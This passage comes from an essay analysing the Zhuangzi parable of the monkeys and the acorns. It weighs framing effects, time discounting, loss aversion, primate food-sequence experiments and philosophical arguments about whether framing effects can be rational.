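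The explanation doesn't apply to the monkeys. Both schedules consist of two meals, one in the morning and one at night, so neither should seem to last longer. The authors also warn against generalizing too freely from one kind of choice to another. They distinguish choices between points in time, such as a small reward now or a larger one later, from choices between periods. They illustrate the second kind with a story by the Qing-dynasty writer Pu Songling, in which a woman offers a man six years as her husband or thirty years as her companion at chess and wine. In a survey of 1,200 people, they found that answers to questions about one kind of choice predicted everyday decisions of the same kind but not of the other, and that gains and losses also had to be treated separately. Debts are losses spread over a period, while the acorns are gains that arrive at two points in a day, so by the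 authors' own reasoning the debt experiments cannot explain why the monkeys were angry.

### The keeper's technique as policy

Ma and colleagues recommend their frames as nudges, changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything or paying them. A government that wants debtors to take the short plan can make its repayment period look short. One that prefers the long plan can make the two periods look alike, so that debtors focus on the size of the payments. The researchers consider such nudges a cheap way to help people make better decisions, and they mention financial technology and health management as other possible uses.

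The article begins with the monkeys and ends by recommending something close to the keeper's technique, but it doesn't discuss the keeper. The technique is closer to the keeper's in the *Liezi* than in the *Zhuangzi*, because a lender or government can use the same graphs to promote whichever debt it prefers. In the last experiment, the squeezed axis drew people toward a plan that cost 1,170 yuan more in total.

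### Real monkeys and apes

Other researchers have tested framing in nonhuman primates by changing how they show food instead of how they word a choice. In a 2015 study, forty chimpanzees and bonobos chose between a fixed amount of a food they liked moderately and an uncertain amount of one they liked more. In one condition, an ape saw one piece of the better food and sometimes received a second. In the other, it saw two pieces and sometimes received only one. The average payoff from the better food was the same in both conditions, but the apes chose it more often when it came with a possible bonus than when it came with a possible loss.

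Earlier experiments at Yale used capuchin monkeys that had learned to trade tokens for apple. One experimenter held out one piece and, half the time, added a second. Another held out two pieces and, half the time, took one back. Both gave one and a half pieces on average, yet the capuchins preferred to trade with the first. In another comparison, one experimenter showed one piece and gave it to the monkey, while the other showed two but always kept one back. The capuchins again preferred the one who showed a single piece. The Yale researchers took this as evidence that capuchins, like people, judge what they get against a reference point and dislike losses.

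These experiments are closer to the disease problem than to the acorns, since they varied what the animals saw first and did not move food from one meal to another. But timing could explain the capuchin results instead. After further experiments with monkeys and humans, another team argued that the two experimenters had differed in how soon they delivered the food. Removing a piece takes a moment, so a capuchin that disliked waiting would avoid the person who did it, regardless of how it felt about losses.

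## Whether the monkeys make a mistake

The case against the monkeys needs three premises:

1. The three-four and four-three schedules are the same option.
2. The monkeys prefer the four-three schedule.
3. A rational chooser does not rank one option differently under two descriptions.

If all three claims are true, the monkeys are irrational. The claim that the schedules are the same is the easiest to doubt, though Ma and colleagues assume it.

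### One option or two

The keeper's second offer moves one acorn from the evening to the morning. He could have changed only the wording by saying "seven a day, three of them in the morning", which gives the monkeys the same acorns at the same times as his first offer. If they had raged at "three in the morning and four at night" but cheered this version, they would have shown a framing effect. Zhuangzi does not tell us how they would have responded to it.

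Anyone who says the schedules are equivalent because only the daily total matters is making a claim about what monkeys ought to value, and has to defend that claim separately. If two jobs pay the same salary, one in January and the other in December, an employee can prefer to be paid in January without having misread either contract.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with Tversky and Kahneman's own test, which treats two options as the same if the chooser, on reflection, considers them the same. A monkey that knew both offers totaled seven could still want the four first.

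Zhuangzi's comment that name and reality are unharmed supports the claim that the monkeys get as many acorns a day under either offer, but it doesn't by itself show that they make a mistake. His verb, *kui* (虧), concerns loss or shortfall, a sense Kjellberg keeps with "no loss." Watson's "no change" is stronger, and the story contradicts it if the time of a meal is part of the reality. Zhuangzi may well have thought the time too trivial to count, but he would then be judging what matters, as the monkeys are.

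The debt experiments have a similar problem, because the plan to pay 12,000 yuan a year leaves open when in the year the money is due. If it is due at the end, the debtor keeps each yuan for an average of five and a half months longer than on the monthly plan. With savings earning 3 percent, the delay is worth about 165 yuan a year, so someone who assumed a year-end payment had a good reason to prefer the yearly plan. If the money is due at the start of the year, the monthly plan is better for the debtor.

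The comparison between words and graphs in the same experiment is a cleaner test because the timing of the payments stays the same. People liked the monthly plan better when they saw it as a graph than when they read a description of it.

### The case for four first

Economists usually describe impatience with a discount factor, which we can call *d*. It gives the value now of something that comes later, as a fraction of what it would be worth at once. If *u*(*n*) is the value of eating *n* acorns at a meal, then, seen from the morning, the four-three schedule is worth *u*(4) + *d* × *u*(3), and the three-four schedule is worth *u*(3) + *d* × *u*(4). Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of having four in the morning:

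(1 − *d*) × (*u*(4) − *u*(3))

Suppose the monkeys value food in the evening at a fraction *d* of what the same food is worth to them in the morning. The four-three schedule is then better than three-four whenever *d* is below 1 and four acorns are better than three. For example, if each acorn is worth one unit and *d* is 0.9, four-three is worth 4 + 2.7 = 6.7 and three-four is worth 3 + 3.6 = 6.6. The monkeys are right to prefer four-three, given how they value food and time.

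A *d* of 0.9 makes the arithmetic easy but is far too low for a wait of half a day. If the same factor applied to every half-day, an acorn promised for next month would be worth less than a five-hundredth of an acorn now. With a more believable *d* of 0.999, the advantage remains but shrinks to a thousandth of an acorn.

Whether it is rational to discount at all is a separate question. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, says that people commonly want their pleasures sooner and their pains later, other things being equal. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, explain that for much of the twentieth century economists used a model in which people discount each successive period by the same factor. Such people are impatient but consistent, since they do not change their plans merely because time has passed. A philosopher may still object that a pleasure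 is not better just because it comes early.

A defender of the monkeys can reply to the philosopher that the evening acorns are only a promise. If the keeper has a 99 percent chance of turning up at night, we can replace *d* with 0.99, and four in the morning is again the better offer. The point is stronger in the *Liezi*, where the keeper is running out of food and intends to trick the monkeys.

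Preferring four acorns in the morning can also make sense for a monkey that is patient and sure the evening acorns will come. A monkey that gets four in the morning can eat three and save one, and so have four at night. A monkey that gets three in the morning cannot eat four then, because the keeper still has the fourth. The four-three schedule therefore allows every division of the food that the three-four schedule does, as well as four in the morning, so even a monkey that prefers a big supper loses nothing by accepting it.

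This assumes that the acorns keep until evening, that no other monkey steals them, and that the monkey can leave one uneaten. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Ericson and Laibson discuss people who want to restrict their own future choices, such as a smoker who flushes her cigarettes. A monkey that doubts its self-control might likewise want the keeper to hold on to the fourth acorn until evening.

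Among economists, Chu, Chien and Lee (2008) come closest to defending the monkeys. They open their paper, *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, with the story and remark that even "ancient monkeys" had a time preference for (4,3) over (3,4). They then ask how natural selection could have produced such preferences. In their model, an animal divides its energy among growth, survival and reproduction. Its time preference is the rate at which it could exchange energy at one age for energy at another without leaving fewer descendants.

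The storage argument has a counterpart in this model. An animal can save energy for later by growing or storing fat, but it cannot use energy it has not yet acquired. The nearest thing to borrowing is getting food from parents and other older relatives. Chu and colleagues write about whole lifetimes, so their results do not show how much a monkey should mind waiting until evening for food. But they treat the monkeys' choice as a preference to be explained, whereas Ma and colleagues treat it as a violation of invariance.

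### Saving the best for last

People do not always want the larger amount first. They tend to save dessert until the end, and many would choose wages that rise over the years, even though they could earn interest on higher wages paid early. George Ainslie (2015), a psychiatrist who studies self-control, gives both examples and suggests that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Ericson and Laibson list the preference for improving sequences as a well-documented finding about choice over time, but when it matters more than discounting is, they say, an open question.

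The keeper's first offer improved over the day, so some people might have been glad of it. The monkeys had the opposite preference, which is no more a mistake than eating dessert first. But according to *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* (Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues, 2014), people can switch from wanting the best reward first to wanting it last when they think of the same rewards as parts of a sequence rather than as separate events. This switch is much closer to a framing effect than anything the keeper does.

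Blanchard and colleagues tested three rhesus macaques with squirts of juice half a second apart. On each trial a monkey received five squirts, then chose between the same five again and a familiar series of equal squirts. By varying the familiar series, the researchers could estimate how much each sequence was worth to the monkey. The macaques valued a rising sequence of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 units above a flat one, and the flat one above a falling sequence of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, although all three totalled 16 units. They also valued a single squirt of 8 units more when it came at the end of the two seconds than at the beginning.

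This contradicts Ainslie's statement that nobody has ever seen an animal prefer to wait for a reward that does not grow. But Blanchard and colleagues suspect that the macaques gave too much weight to the squirts they had tasted last, which would be a fault of memory more than a liking for delay. Zhuangzi's monkeys have not tasted anything when they react, so this fault could not affect them in the same way.

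In other experiments, macaques behaved more like the monkeys in the story. In an earlier study that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, macaques preferred to get the better of two rewards first, perhaps because they had too little training to learn that the other was still to come. In *Get It While It's Hot*, four macaques chose the order of four foods, and each took its favourite first and its second favourite next.

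It can be reasonable to prefer a larger meal in the morning when the day's total is the same, but one of Blanchard and colleagues' findings is much harder to excuse. Their macaques preferred a sequence of 2, 2, 2 and 8 units of juice to the same sequence with one more unit at the end. It is hard to see how a thirsty monkey benefits from getting less juice.

### Fury and delight

Zhuangzi never has the monkeys choose between the two schedules, but it is natural to infer from their moods that they preferred the second. The strength of their reaction is harder to justify, because even with the exaggerated discount factor of 0.9, the schedules differ in value by only a tenth of an acorn.

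Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than we enjoy an equal gain, is the usual explanation for strong reactions to small changes. Ainslie describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and few would swap. In small trades like these, owning an object typically almost doubles what people think it is worth. We can therefore count a loss as roughly twice as important as an equal gain.

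If the keeper's first offer is the monkeys' reference point, however, loss aversion predicts that they would dislike the second offer, yet in the story it pleases them. Moving from three-four to four-three gives them one acorn in the morning and takes one away at night. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the gain counts as 1 and the loss as 2, so the change should feel like a net loss of 1. If the monkeys discount the evening loss by a factor *d*, it counts as 2*d*. They would then welcome the change only if *d* were below one half, meaning that they cared less than half as much about an acorn at night as about one in the morning.

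The prediction improves if the monkeys already expected the four-three schedule. The first offer would then move an acorn from breakfast to supper, which would feel like a loss, and the second would restore what they had expected. Ainslie reports a similar pattern in people, who say they would pay more to prevent a delivery from being delayed than to bring it forward by the same amount. But this explanation assumes the monkeys had an earlier ration, and nothing in Zhuangzi's story suggests that they did.

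A simpler explanation is that the monkeys think only about the morning. They are angry at three acorns because that is too few, and delighted at four because that is more, even though they will get one fewer at night. This accounts for both moods without any special arithmetic, and it is close to Koga's description of people too absorbed in what is in front of them.

If this is right, the monkeys' real failing is that they neglect the evening, not that they respond to wording. An observer would find it hard to tell this neglect from impatience. In a model by the economists Gabaix and Laibson, people who foresee the future poorly behave as if they discounted it, and they do so less when they have more relevant experience or more time to think.

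An offer of three acorns in the morning and five at night could help separate the two. A monkey with a discount factor of 0.9 should value this at 7.5, compared with 6.7 for the four-three schedule, and accept it. A monkey that never thinks about supper would still insist on four in the morning. Refusing an extra acorn to avoid waiting until evening would be much better evidence of foolishness than anything in the story.

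### Can a framing effect be rational?

If the two schedules really are one option under two descriptions, most decision theorists would say the monkeys make a mistake. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks this conclusion is too quick, because a rational person can knowingly value the same thing differently under different descriptions.

Bermúdez takes his examples from tragedy. Agamemnon, whose fleet is stuck without wind, can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Dohrn (2024) explains in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* that, for Bermúdez, each description brings out reasons that lose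 their force when we step back from that description. So there may be no neutral point of view from which Agamemnon can weigh all his reasons together.

Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, thinks these preferences hold only when other things are equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee without being inconsistent. Similarly, Agamemnon can generally prefer failing his fleet to murdering his daughter and still decide, all things considered, to sacrifice her. Weisel and Zultan (2022) make the related objection that Bermúdez has confused preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes, which people trade off all the time.

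Dohrn's own objection is that preferences guide action, so when Macbeth deliberately kills King Duncan, we have good reason to think that he prefers killing him to sparing him. We can call his inclination to spare Duncan a wish rather than a preference. Bermúdez takes Macbeth's later remorse as a sign that he already had the contrary preference when he killed Duncan, but Dohrn replies that Macbeth may have changed his mind, or may still have conflicting desires. Bermúdez can answer that preferences are states of mind that need not show up in action. The dispute is then partly about how to use the word "preference", though Lau's example of the coffee drinker shows that we can account for someone being torn without giving up invariance.

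Even if Bermúdez is right, his argument does little to defend the monkeys. Agamemnon knows that his two descriptions fit the same act, and he is torn because each brings out something of great importance. The usual complaint about the monkeys is that they don't notice that both offers give them the same number of acorns, and their choice doesn't seem to involve a tragic conflict like his.

In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025), McKenzie, Sher and colleagues argue that description invariance depends on two hidden assumptions, and that framing effects need not be irrational when either is false. The first is that a rational person's preferences are complete. For any two options, she must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent. If she is indifferent, the smallest improvement to either option would make her prefer it. But someone may value a hat at between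 $10 and $20 and have no exact figure in mind. She may have no preference between the hat and $14, and still have none if the offer rises to $15. If she takes the hat under one description and the money under another, neither choice is worse than the alternative.

This is a good defence of arbitrary choices, but it does not fit the monkeys. A monkey with no settled view about the schedules might accept either, and we would not expect it to be furious about one of them. Also, if it can store acorns, it has a reason to rank the four-three schedule at least as high as the three-four schedule.

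McKenzie and colleagues also question whether people want to obey invariance. Kahneman and Tversky had reported that people who gave conflicting answers wished to be consistent, but offered only anecdotes as evidence. In one experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, people answered both versions of the disease problem, and 71 percent chose the safe program when it was described in terms of lives saved, compared with 55 percent when it was described in terms of deaths. Participants then saw the two versions side by side and rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, from −3 to 3. Those who had answered differently gave an average rating of 1.3, and the others gave 0.1. Reading arguments for and against invariance made almost no difference. These figures leave out nearly half the participants, who failed a question about the arguments, and people can approve of their own mistakes.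 But anyone who appeals to the chooser's considered view has to accept that it may not favour invariance.

### What the keeper's words could tell the monkeys

The other hidden assumption is that the choice of words carries no information. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a four-ounce measuring cup holding two ounces of water. People are more likely to call it "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener who hears that can reasonably guess that it used to be full. Speakers also reveal their opinions this way. People describing a research team's record were more likely to count its successes when the team was strong than when it was weak. Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) likewise think that many framing effects come from sensible habits of interpreting what other people say.

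This explanation works better for some framing effects than for others. McKenzie and colleagues admit that nobody has shown what information a reader could take from the wording of the disease problem to favour either program. The monkeys get even less information from the keeper's wording. He states both numbers each time and puts the morning before the evening, as almost anyone would. If he had said "seven a day, three of them in the morning", the monkeys might have wondered why he singled out the smaller meal. With the wording he uses, they can learn something only from which schedule he offers.

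A keeper who proposes the smaller meal first might be short of acorns that morning, or hoping to make the monkeys wait. From his second offer, the monkeys learn that he could spare a fourth acorn at breakfast after all, and that he gives in when they complain. Because they depend on him for every meal, knowing that he gives in may be more useful to them than the extra acorn. In the *Liezi*, however, the keeper planned to give in from the start, so the monkeys would be wrong to think that their complaints changed his mind.
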